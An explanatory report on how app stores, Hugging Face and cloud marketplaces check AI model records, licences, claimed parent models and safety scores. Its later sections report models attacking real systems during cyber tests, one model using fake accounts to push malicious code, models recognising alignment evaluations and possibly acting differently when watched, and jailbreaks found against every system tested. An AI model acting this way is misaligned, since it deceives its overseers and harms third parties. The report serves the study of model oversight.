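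Permit checks can also remove the wrong products, and they would pass a dangerous app whose paperwork was complete. In its notice to OpenCat, Apple said that ChatGPT had no permit but did not suggest that the app had harmed anyone. A government that controls the permits can also use them to keep out services it dislikes for political reasons.

Stores have good reason to leave claims about training data to people who can inspect the records, but much less reason to accept a written statement about labels, which they can test on their own phones. They could model these tests on the random checks in Article 31 of the DSA, but test the apps instead of consulting a database. If a store tested a random tenth of its generative AI apps each month, an app that never labelled its output would have a 28% chance of escaping the test for a year (0.9^12).

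## Model records on Hugging Face

An app store can hardly inspect an AI model that runs on someone else's server, but Hugging Face hosts the models along with the records developers publish about them. Researchers have measured how complete these records are and have begun to check some of them against the models' weights.

### What developers upload

Each model has a repository, an online folder that keeps past versions of its files. It holds the weights, a configuration file with technical details such as the number of layers, and usually a model card. The card starts with metadata fields, short standard entries that software can read. These include the licence, the training datasets and the *parent* (the existing model that the developer started from). Many developers *fine-tune* a parent, meaning they train it further on their own data. The page can also show test scores.

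Most of this record is optional. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes the parent field as optional and unverified. Developers can also leave out the standard template's sections on bias, risks and limitations, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Hugging Face's policy requires a licence file, but *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) notes that the company does not enforce this.

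Developers have a stronger reason to get the configuration file right than the parent field, where a wrong entry breaks nothing. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) explains that Transformers, Hugging Face's own software library, cannot load a model without the configuration file.

Hugging Face also scans uploaded files for malware and for passwords that developers included by accident. These artefact checks protect people's computers and accounts, but they don't test the model card's claims.

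Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, up from about 300,000 in August 2023. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports that developers created 1,145,805 of them in 2025, or about 4,600 per working day. A hundred full-time reviewers would have about ten minutes for each new repository and no time for updates to old ones. Hugging Face also has much less money than Apple or Google. FW.MEDIA's *HUGGING FACE* (2026) puts a reported $12.9 billion offer for the company at nearly 86 times its annualised revenue, which implies revenue of about $150 million.

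### How complete the records are

Four studies have counted what the records contain. Jewitt and colleagues collected the metadata of every model on the hub. Chae and colleagues read the cards of the 500 most downloaded models, and Erfan and colleagues examined models with more than 100 downloads. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded the content of 100 cards.

| Study | Sample | Share of models with each item |
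| --- | --- | --- |
| Jewitt and colleagues | 1,922,385 models, August 2025 | Parent 29.6%, training dataset 7.1% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded, January 2026 | Card 99.6%, licence 85.0%, safety-specific fields 75.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | Licence 73.1%, dataset 39.4%, technical limitations 16.7%, safety risk assessment 9.8% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards, 2025 | Safety evaluation about 65% |

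The figures in different rows are not comparable because the samples and methods differ. Most of the hub's models have few users, and their developers may see little point in documenting them. This probably explains much of the gap between 7.1% and 39.4% for datasets.

A record can be correct even when an entry is missing. A developer who trained a model from scratch has no parent model to name, and one who ran no safety tests has none to report. Some of the 70.4% of models with no named parent therefore have correct records.

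A filled-in entry is not necessarily informative either. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words associated with a list of AI risks from the US standards agency NIST. They found at least one word about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in the cards of 256 models. It is unlikely that half of the hub's most popular models come with a real disclosure about such dangers. Some cards may have matched for other reasons, such as mentioning a biology test. A keyword search also can't distinguish a vague warning from a detailed test report, and Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections contain only warnings such as "may generate harmful content".

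Mamirov and colleagues avoided part of this problem by separating detailed sections from brief mentions, and they found that the safety evaluations were often superficial. The 100 cards had 947 different section names. Usage information alone appeared under 97 of them, so a script that looks for one standard heading would miss most of it.

Language models can handle this variety. In a second test, Mamirov and colleagues had three language models vote on how complete the public documentation of 50 models was, for less than $3 in total. At the same price per model, Hugging Face could grade all 2.9 million models for under $174,000. But this would still check only the documentation, so invented test results would pass.

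Erfan and colleagues tried a more formal approach, the *AI bill of materials*, which is a machine-readable list of what went into a model. They used a free tool that builds the list from a model's repository and scores its completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7.

The score is too generous in giving every model 20 points for entries that the tool fills in itself, such as the list's format and serial number. Nearly every list had a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

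In other respects the score is probably too harsh. The tool found no statement of intended use for any of the models, whereas Mamirov and colleagues found that roughly 60% of their 100 cards discussed uses to avoid. The tool probably missed some statements of intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may have affected their results.

Developers leave so much out partly because of time pressure and technical complexity, according to a survey of 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026). Some respondents could not trace a model's ancestry because an earlier developer had not documented it, much as app developers often don't know what their SDKs collect. Only about 7% of the invited publishers replied, and those who did may care more about documentation than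 most.

### Licence labels without licences

The licence is one of the easiest parts of a record to check. Jewitt and colleagues studied three popular *permissive* licences, MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD-3-Clause, which let others use, change and share a work on a few simple conditions. Anyone who passes the work on must include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues call it "permissive washing" when someone labels a work with such a licence but leaves out these documents.

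They traced supply chains from a dataset to a model trained on it, and then to an application that uses the model. They started from the metadata of the 1.9 million models and kept those with at least one "like", along with their ancestors. They used the same metadata to identify the datasets that developers had named. To find applications, they searched GitHub for each model's name. A name can appear in a comment, so they analysed the code and kept only applications with a command that loads a model. They also dropped projects with no GitHub stars.

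This left 124,278 chains. In 28,724 of them, the dataset, the model and the application all had one of the three licences. Jewitt and colleagues then used software to search the files for at least 90% of the licence's text and for a copyright notice.

| | Number | Licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
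| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Big companies did no better than amateurs. Only seven of the 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations had both documents. Jewitt and colleagues also checked 2,104 cases in which an application used a model with complete documents. The application had kept the model's copyright notice in only 121 of them.

The contrast between applications and models is partly due to the method. The researchers took each model's licence from its metadata but each application's licence from its files, so an application with no licence text was unlikely to enter the sample. A fairer comparison uses all the chains, whatever the licence. On that basis, 93.4% of the models had no separate licence file, against 39.8% of the applications. The GitHub applications still do much better, perhaps because GitHub is designed to hold the licence in a file,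 while Hugging Face is designed to hold it in a field on the model card.

It is less clear how much this matters. Jewitt and colleagues, who stress that they are not lawyers, argue that without the text a user may fall outside the licence and have no permission at all. But the conditions bind people who pass on somebody else's work. A developer who uploads an original model and labels it "Apache 2.0" breaks no condition and has made it fairly plain that they intend to share it, so the record is incomplete but not false. The conditions do apply to someone who uploads a fine-tuned version of another company's model, which makes leaving out the text harder to excuse.

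Some licence labels are probably false, because they permit uses that the parent model's licence forbids. In their metadata study, Ajibode and colleagues traced licences from parent models to their children and found conflicts in 34.8% of the distinct licence sequences. In the most common conflict, the parent's licence forbids commercial use but the child's permits it. The percentage is of distinct sequences rather than models, so the share of models affected could be quite different. Hugging Face could detect such conflicts by comparing two metadata fields.

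Hugging Face could supply most of the missing licence texts even more easily. When a developer picks a licence from a menu, the site could add the standard text and ask who owns the copyright. That would complete the record, but it wouldn't establish that the developer has the right to grant the licence.

### Checking a claimed parent

A hub can test the parent field against the weights, because fine-tuning usually leaves a model's weights close to its parent's. Models trained separately from scratch start from different random numbers, so their weights end up unrelated even if the models have the same design.

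Outsiders have used this fact to expose false claims. In June 2024, for example, they showed that a project called Llama3-V had largely copied another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. But each case depended on someone having the skills and time to investigate. Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA to make the comparison routine.

Their tool doesn't need to download the whole model. For each large table of weights, it reads 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers. The position of the blocks depends only on the table's role, layer and size, so the tool samples two models of the same shape in exactly the same places. If *x* and *y* are the two lists of sampled numbers, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

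cos(*x*, *y*) = Σ*x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / (√Σ*x*ᵢ² × √Σ*y*ᵢ²)

A value near 1 means the two models' weights point in almost the same direction, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. A compressed copy of the language model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. For a model of this size, the tool takes around two minutes and reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes.

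The tool also compares three other features, including how widely the weights vary in each layer, and combines the results into a probability. It reports a match only at 0.90 or above. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it gives no verdict and labels the evidence suggestive. It also does not choose between two closely related parents, such as two versions of Mistral-7B, when they fit equally well.

Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA this way because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match. A 2025 dispute shows why. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between features of Huawei's model Pangu Pro MoE and a model from Alibaba, and Huawei denied copying it. People argued over the number for days before anyone compared it with the usual range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. modelDNA prints that comparison with every score and describes its results as statistical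 consistency rather than proof.

To measure errors, Bin Adil and Aamir used models whose parents the publishing organisations had documented elsewhere, since the parent field was the thing they wanted to check. The tool named the correct parent for all 13 models in the main test and reported no match for any of 107 unrelated pairs. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94 and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66. (The paper also describes the range from 0.50 to 0.90 as empty, which contradicts the second figure.)

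These are good results from a small test. With no errors in 107 pairs, the true rate of false matches could still be as high as about 2.8% at 95% confidence. If a hub compared a million models with one wrong parent each, that rate would produce about 28,000 false matches. The 13 successes are also compatible with the tool missing a fifth of true parents.

The main test also left out two awkward models. One was SOLAR-10.7B, which a developer made by expanding a 32-layer parent to 48 layers. The tool returned "no match" for it. Bin Adil and Aamir consider this expected because the tool also reports the difference in layers, but anyone who read only the verdict would doubt a true record.

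Developers also *merge* models by mixing their weights, and the tool can sometimes work out how they were mixed. A merged model's sample is roughly a weighted sum of its parents' samples, *y* ≈ α₁*x*₁ + α₂*x*₂ + …, where the proportions α add up to 1, and the tool finds the proportions that fit best. The developer of Monarch-7B had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool found 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still did not certify the model as a merge, partly because two of the parents were very similar.

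Hugging Face could run such a tool on every upload. At two minutes per repository, checking all those created in 2025 would have kept about five ordinary computers busy for a year. The tool would need a larger database of possible parents than modelDNA's, which has only 37. A determined cheat could also defeat three of the four comparisons by rearranging the weights without changing what the model does. But most developers who leave the field blank or fill it in wrongly probably aren't trying to hide anything.

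### Claims that the weights cannot confirm

The same files reveal little about training data. Gorwa and Veale report that researchers have shown that the language model GPT-J memorised at least 1% of its training text. But as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, getting a model to recite a text could at most disprove a claim that it wasn't trained on that text, and failing to get it to do so wouldn't confirm the claim.

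Weight comparisons also miss *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. The new model may copy the existing model's behaviour, including which requests it refuses, without sharing any of its weights. Chae and colleagues point out that developers rarely disclose such influences in a standard form. A hub could therefore verify the parent a developer named and still not know where the model's safety behaviour came from.

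Software can also predict missing entries. In their metadata study, Ajibode and colleagues trained a program on the names of settings in configuration files and on the tags attached to each model. It predicted a model's type correctly in 97.7% of cases and its task in 91.3%. Unlike modelDNA, it always gives an answer, which makes it useful for suggesting entries that a developer can correct during an upload, but unsuitable for filling in licences, which only the owner can grant.

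Claims about safety testing are even harder to verify. Suppose a model card states that outside experts spent two weeks trying to make the model give dangerous advice. If the developer changed nothing as a result, the hub can't confirm the claim from the weights, because they would be the same without the testing. The hub could ask for the experts' names and report, or run its own tests on the model.

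Confirming a model's parent would at least help people interpret such claims. If a developer fine-tunes a model and copies the safety section from the parent's card, the test results apply to the parent, and fine-tuning may have weakened the safeguards that were tested. A hub that had confirmed the parent could compare the two cards and ask the developer whether anyone had repeated the tests on the fine-tuned model.

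### Deciding what a model is for

Even an accurate record doesn't settle whether a hub should host a model. Gorwa and Veale explain that moderators can judge a model by its intended use, by misuse that has already happened, or by its likely uses. Judging past misuse or likely uses takes a lot of work, since moderators would have to follow what people do with a model elsewhere or predict what they might do. Intended use is the easiest to judge because moderators can read it in the title and the model card, but that means relying on a self-report.

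The image-model site Civitai shows the weakness of relying on uploaders to label their own models. In 2023 it promised that human moderators would review new images from models that uploaders had marked as representing a real person or a child. Gorwa and Veale observe that someone who sets out to make images of child abuse is unlikely to volunteer for review.

Hugging Face's first terms of service, in 2021, had only a general clause against misleading or unlawful content. In June 2023, a year after the GPT-4chan affair, the company published a long list of restricted content, including content that tries to generate code for gaining unauthorised access to computers. Read literally, that rule could cover Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the model is mainly a general-purpose tool, and banning every model able to write such code would exclude most of the best ones.

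The company also enforces the licences, some of them vague, that developers attach to their models. In 2023 it removed a model that apparently let people create recordings of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. Staff cited the licence of the underlying software, which prohibited political use. Hugging Face at first hid the details of the removal request, then said the rights holder had made it. Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether official pressure was behind the request. Stricter licence checks would give governments and companies more opportunities to get models removed in this way.

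Those cases all date from when the hub was independent and about a tenth of its present size. The Information's *Nvidia Agrees to Buy Open Source AI Platform Hugging Face* reports, citing one unnamed person, that Nvidia has agreed to pay $12.9 billion for the company. FW.MEDIA argues that the more a buyer used the hub to favour its own products, the more it would damage the neutrality that makes the hub valuable. Nvidia also publishes models on the hub, so after a sale Hugging Face would be checking the records of its parent company and of that company's competitors. Favouritism would be easier to spot if anyone could repeat the checks from the public files, as they can with modelDNA.

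## Re-running developers' tests

Hugging Face holds the weights of the models it lists, so it can rerun a developer's test and compare the result with the score on the model card. In February 2026 the company launched Community Evals, a system that could make such checks routine. Developers publish their scores in a standard form, and a badge marks any score that comes from a test on Hugging Face's own computers.

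### Scores, submissions and badges

The system uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. The maintainer of a benchmark on the hub adds a file that specifies how to run it, then asks Hugging Face to approve it. The site collects models' reported scores and displays them on a leaderboard.

Each score is stored in a file in the model's repository. According to Hugging Face's documentation, *Evaluation Results*, the file must name the benchmark and the task and give a number. The date, the version of the questions, the settings and any link to evidence are optional, so a developer can publish a score of 0.412 with nothing to support it.

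Anyone can add a score to someone else's model by opening a *pull request*, a proposed change to the repository that its owner can accept or close. Three badges tell readers where a score comes from:

| Badge | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Community | Somebody proposed the score in a pull request that the owner has not accepted |
| Source | The score comes with a link to test logs, a paper or another page |
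| Verified | The test ran on Hugging Face's computers with a set tool, which produced a valid token |

The source badge is weaker than it looks, because the link may lead only to the developer's own model card.

Community scores count towards the leaderboard while their pull request is open. But model authors can close the request and hide results, according to Hugging Face's launch post, *Community Evals* (2026). Suppose a university repeats a developer's safety test and finds that the model complies with 6% of harmful requests, not the 1% the developer reported. The developer can close the university's submission, and visitors to the model's page will again see only the 1% figure. The hub keeps a history of changes, but few people who download a model will search that history for rejected scores.

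Authors need some power to close submissions, since a competitor could otherwise post an invented bad score. A valid token would largely remove that risk. The community and verified badges have separate conditions, so an outsider's submission could in principle qualify for both. Hugging Face could stop authors from closing submissions that do.

### How a score becomes verified

The verified badge requires Inspect, an open-source testing tool from Britain's AISI. The process has five steps:

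1. The benchmark's file sets out the task and the scoring method in a format based on Inspect's.
2. The developer, or anyone else, starts the test in HF Jobs, a service that runs programs on Hugging Face's computers.
3. Inspect puts the questions to the model, scores the answers and calculates the result.
4. The run produces a token, a piece of text that works like a tamper-proof receipt.
5. The tester copies the token into the model's results file beside the score. If the token is valid, the page shows the badge.

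A token shows that a test ran once under controlled conditions. The launch post's claim that these badges prove a result can be reproduced is slightly too strong, because a second run could give a somewhat different score. The documentation calls the token "cryptographic proof of auditable evaluation" but doesn't explain what it is tied to. The token would need to identify the score, the version of the questions and the exact weights. Otherwise a developer could test a cautious version of a model and attach the token to a less cautious one.

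Developers also choose which tests to run and which results to post. A developer could run ten safety benchmarks and publish only the three best scores, each with a genuine badge.

### No verified scores by October 2026

VIDRAFT, a South Korean AI company, counted the badges on October 22, 2026, and *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026) reports the results. Hugging Face had 49 official benchmarks, 44 of which had scores. None of the 1,108 scores, which came from 102 organisations, was verified, so the hub had no verified safety scores. The benchmarks that Blanco names test abilities such as competition mathematics, law exams and general knowledge.

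VIDRAFT has an interest in these rankings, since its models led 11 of the 44 leaderboards. But the count does not favor the company, because its 11 first places were as unverified as everyone else's. Anyone can also repeat the count through the hub's public interface.

VIDRAFT had described its settings in the optional notes for all 11 of its first-place results, but other organisations had done so for only 17 of their 33. Without any notes, an outsider can hardly repeat the test.

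The word "official" can also mislead. In September VIDRAFT announced that one model had come first on five leaderboards officially recognised by Hugging Face (이, 2026, *비드래프트 '다윈-180B-RSI', 허깅페이스 5개 벤치마크 1위*). Hugging Face had approved the benchmarks but had not checked the scores.

The lack of verified scores may have a few causes. Hugging Face still describes the feature as a work in progress. A developer also gains little from repeating a test on Hugging Face's computers when all 44 first places went to unverified scores. And some models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, are expensive to run.

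Technical capacity is probably not the main obstacle. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes testing six open models on a Google engineering benchmark using only Hugging Face's infrastructure. In such tests, each task can contain a whole software project and take the model tens or hundreds of steps, and a second model may have to grade the result. Sending a model a few hundred harmful requests and recording its answers is much simpler.

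### A different meaning of "verified"

Evaluation Cards, a website that collects test results from many sources, also marks some as verified. It belongs to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions who want to improve how people report AI tests. According to EvalEval's *Get a verified checkmark*, a result earns the mark if an organisation submits it through its own Hugging Face account. The mark means that the numbers "come straight from the source".

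The checkmark protects organisations against impersonation, which matters on a site that accepts results from anyone. But the scores are still self-reported, so a developer could invent one, submit it through the official account and receive the checkmark.

EvalEval has a tool that sends the same results to Community Evals. One number could therefore appear as verified on Evaluation Cards and unverified on the model's page, with both sites applying their rules correctly. A label such as "submitted by the developer" would be clearer.

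Evaluation Cards is more useful for finding out whether a test can be repeated at all. EvalEval's *How to use Evaluation Cards* describes four ratings, for reproducibility, completeness, provenance and comparability. To raise these ratings, developers must document details such as the maximum answer length and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words.

### Why two runs can disagree

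According to the launch post for Community Evals, model cards, papers and testing platforms report different scores for the same models. A score depends on how the tester runs the test and counts the answers, so a discrepancy does not mean that anyone has lied.

VIDRAFT reports that its model scored 100 on AIME 2026, a mathematics benchmark, with only the most common of 16 answers to each question counted. The model's average accuracy was 98.75. The score of 100 put it 2.3 points ahead of the nearest rival, so if the rival's score is a plain average, more than half of the lead comes from this scoring method.

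Safety scores can shift much further. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, independently on each attempt. A tester who makes every request ten times, and counts it as a success if any attempt works, will record a rate of 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%. Both figures are correct, but a hub that compared them without reading the test settings would wrongly accuse the developer of misreporting.

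Small gaps may also be due to chance. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, VIDRAFT's model led by 0.12 points. Blanco puts the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, at about 0.42 points, so the lead is too small to show which model is better.

A re-run can also reproduce a misleading score. Many benchmark questions are public, and a model that was trained on them may have memorized the answers. Hugging Face acknowledges that Community Evals won't stop developers from training on test questions. A re-run with the same questions would produce the same inflated score, which could then earn a verified badge. Similarly, a developer could train a model that refuses the exact prompts in a published safety test but still answers similar ones.

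Outside testers can avoid this by writing their own questions, but then their score is not comparable with the developer's, as happened with Kimi K3. A hub could solve the problem by running both the published questions and new ones. The published questions would show whether the developer reported the score accurately, and a much lower score on new questions of similar difficulty would suggest that the model had memorised the published ones. The new questions would have to stay private, or models could soon memorise them too.

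### How many prompts a safety test needs

Suppose a model card states that a model complies with 1% of harmful requests. The hub has 300 prompts of the kind the developer used. If the card is right, the hub should see about three compliant answers, but chance could easily produce five or six. Say the hub flags the model only if it sees eight or more. For a true compliance rate *p*, the chance of a flag is:

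1 − Σ C(300, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(300 − *k*), summed over *k* = 0 to 7

Here C(300, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* prompts out of 300. The formula adds up the chances of seeing zero to seven compliant answers and subtracts the total from 1.

| True compliance rate | Chance that the hub flags the model |
| --- | --- |
| 1%, as the card states | 1% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 3% | 68% |
| 5% | 98% |

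Running 300 prompts is enough to catch a developer who reports a fifth of the true rate, but one who reports half of it will usually pass.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate matters on a hub of this size. If Hugging Face tested 10,000 accurate cards, it would wrongly flag about 115 of them. It could retest every flagged model with 300 new prompts. Only one or two of the 10,000 accurate cards would then fail both tests, compared with about 97% of the models with a true rate of 5%.

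Rarer behaviour takes far more prompts to measure. To distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 5 in 10,000 equally well, the hub needs about 30,000 prompts, so that it expects the same 3 and 15 compliant answers. The difference may matter a great deal for the most dangerous requests, because over a million attempts a model would give 100 dangerous answers at the lower rate and 500 at the higher one.

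These calculations assume that the hub can tell which answers comply. A second model would probably have to grade the tens of thousands of answers, and its mistakes could affect the result more than anything else. If the grader wrongly counts 2% of refusals as compliance, a model that actually complies 1% of the time will appear to comply about 3% of the time. The hub would then flag an accurate card 68% of the time. People could prevent this by reading every answer that the grader marks as compliant, usually a small number, but they would not find the compliant answers that the grader missed.

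### Which prompts, and which safeguards

A compliance rate measures how a model responds to a particular set of prompts. A model that refuses 99% of plain requests may comply with almost all of them once somebody finds a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets round its safety training. A British government press release from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reported that AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The time its testers needed to find a general jailbreak had risen roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours.

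A claim of 1% on plain requests remains true after someone discovers a jailbreak. But most readers will take it to mean that the model is hard to misuse, so a gatekeeper would have to decide whether to test the narrow claim or this broader one. For the broader claim, the time skilled people need to break the safeguards is a better measure than a percentage.

Some safeguards are outside the model's weights. According to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, these two Anthropic products are the same model, but Fable has additional classifiers, separate programs that screen for forbidden content. If a developer measured a rate of 1% with such classifiers switched on, a hub that tested the weights alone would probably find a higher rate. Both results would be accurate, but the hub's would be more relevant to people who download the weights, because they can leave the classifiers out.

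Testers sometimes deliberately remove a model's safeguards. Anthropic calls this standard practice in cybersecurity tests, which are meant to measure what the model can do, but it can be dangerous. Anthropic was describing four incidents in which its models, running without their usual cyber safeguards, attacked real systems during tests built by one outside company. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In a separate test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A hub that re-ran developers' cyber tests would take on this risk with each capable model it tested. The risk is much lower in tests that only ask a model for text.

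A re-run also covers only the weights the tester used. Hugging Face can remove a badge when the files in a repository change and test popular fine-tuned versions separately, but it cannot test a version that someone makes on their own computer.

### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) raised doubts about that. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off. In one test, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

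A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic looked for signs of an effect on behaviour by scoring transcripts of its own automated tests from 1 to 10, using tools that read a model's internal activity (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts scored that high, compared with 32% for the older Claude Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

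A model that becomes more cautious in tests will look safer than it is. In the worst case, it would refuse every harmful request whenever it suspected a test. If it suspected one on 96% of the prompts and complied with 5% of the rest, the measured compliance rate would be 0.04 × 5%, or 0.2%. A hub running 300 prompts would expect fewer than one compliant answer and would almost certainly accept a claimed rate of 1%, although the rate in ordinary use could be 5%. AISI's 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way.

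Even well-equipped testers find it hard to measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. After the incident with the fake accounts, both Anthropic and AISI found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagreed about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of the test.

Reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers can show whether it has recognised a test, but this method is becoming less reliable. AISI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model in its tests could manage only problems that would take the student about six minutes. A model with that ability might recognise a test without writing anything about it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*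 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, concludes that many of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening, some faster than expected.

The models in these examples are closed, so no hub lists their weights. But AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro showed that the best open models are not far behind, and open models may come to recognise tests as often as closed ones do. A hub would then have one advantage over a marketplace that holds only an endpoint, because it could examine a model's internal activity during a test, as Anthropic does.

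It could also make its tests look more like ordinary use. A fixed list of harmful requests, all in the same format, is easy to recognise, especially if the list is public. Prompts based on real conversations would be harder to identify as a test, but the results would no longer be comparable with the developer's score on the standard list.

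## Cloud marketplaces and resold model access

Cloud companies are in some ways better placed than a model hub to test models. They run many of the models they sell, their customers are mostly businesses that pay under contract, and they list far fewer products than an app store. In July 2025 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, opened a marketplace category for AI agents, which are systems in which a model plans and carries out tasks using other software. Kurakundi's *AWS Partner Guide to AI Agents and Tools in AWS Marketplace* announced "hundreds of agent solutions", while Apple's store has about 2.2 million apps. Ten employees could review 500 agents in ten weeks if each agent took one person a full working day.

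In practice, the three biggest cloud providers (AWS, Microsoft and Google) mostly check who the seller is, whether billing works and whether the software is secure.

### What the clouds check before listing

A company that sells hosted software through AWS Marketplace supplies bank and tax details, licence terms and accounts for testing, according to AWS's *SaaS product integration checklist*. AWS reviews each product and its description on submission and continues to check it afterwards. Many of the rules are commercial. For example, at least one price must be above zero, and the description must not send buyers to another cloud.

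Some products also install software in the buyer's own AWS account. The seller must have that software scanned, and containers (packaged programs) must be free of critical vulnerabilities. These artefact checks examine the software itself, and a seller can dispute a finding or ask for more time to fix it. But AWS's *AI agent products* allows agents that sellers host themselves, and the scans don't cover those agents.

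AWS has expanded its rules for sellers, according to the seller guide's *Document history*. In October 2025 it added a note about confirming that agents use reasoning models and can act autonomously. This helps keep ordinary chatbots out of the agent category, but an agent could meet the condition and still be dangerous. In April 2026 AWS added security policies on data protection, vulnerabilities and incident response.

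Google asks the seller of an agent to accept a vendor agreement and nominate the agent through a Google representative. The seller also submits an Agent Card, a file that declares what the agent can do, and Google Cloud validates it. Before publication, Google reviews the product details, pricing, technical integration, security and business. Google does not list the safety of the agent's behaviour as a separate part of this review.

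Sellers on Google Cloud's marketplace don't have to name the model inside an AI agent, because "Foundational Model" is an optional detail on the listing form. A buyer who doesn't know which model an agent uses can't look up that model's safety results.

Microsoft sells models through a catalogue called Foundry. It scans the "highest-visibility" ones for malware, vulnerabilities, hidden backdoors and signs of tampering, and notes the scan on their model cards. For the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, it also had experts examine the source code and attack the system before release. This work mainly protects customers' computers and data. Microsoft warns that no scan catches everything, and that customers should base their trust in a model mainly on their own view of its developer.

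In their terms, the cloud providers also disclaim some responsibility for what they sell. Buyers on AWS Marketplace make their agreements with the seller, and AWS "is not a party to these agreements". On Google's marketplace, the seller of an agent provides all the support. Microsoft has evaluated the models that it sells directly, using its own responsible AI standards, but it states that all others "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". These other models include Anthropic's and open models from Hugging Face.

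In both cases, Microsoft tells customers to do their own safety testing, and it sells a tool for this that works best in English. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o attacks the customer's application, and another grades the answers for things such as violent or sexual content. In Microsoft's own comparison, the automated grades matched human grades less often for violence and hate than for sexual content and self-harm.

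### Safety scores that Microsoft measures itself

Microsoft also publishes safety leaderboards for part of its catalogue. Unlike the scores on most model cards, these come from tests that Microsoft runs itself, using three public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Score | Microsoft's content filters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | Respond to harmful requests, such as for help with cybercrime | Share of requests that succeed; lower is safer | Off |
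| ToxiGen | Tell hateful sentences about 13 minority groups from harmless ones | Accuracy of the classification (F1); higher is better | Off |
| WMDP | Answer questions on biological, chemical and cyber security | Share answered correctly; higher means more dangerous knowledge | On |

HarmBench comes closest to checking a safety disclosure. Microsoft's software sends each HarmBench request to the model, and an automated evaluator decides whether the answer is harmful. If 10 of 200 requests produce harmful answers, the "attack success rate" is 5%. With the filters off, the score reflects only the model's own behavior, so a buyer could compare it with a developer's claim about refusals.

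Microsoft measures the attack success rate without jailbreaks or other attacks. It sends the requests as written, whereas the original HarmBench study applied 16 kinds of attack to them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, which covers a similar version without attacks, marks the benchmark as saturated. That usually means leading models score too well for the results to distinguish between them.

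Testing models with attacks can reveal large differences in how well they resist jailbreaks. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed by a factor of more than 100. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and no general jailbreak was found for less than about $14,000. Attacks succeeded against both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

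The other two benchmarks test recognition and knowledge, which are less direct measures of how a model behaves. A model that recognises hate speech well may still write it on request, and one that knows a lot about viruses may refuse to share the dangerous details. Microsoft acknowledges that no single public benchmark covers all of model safety.

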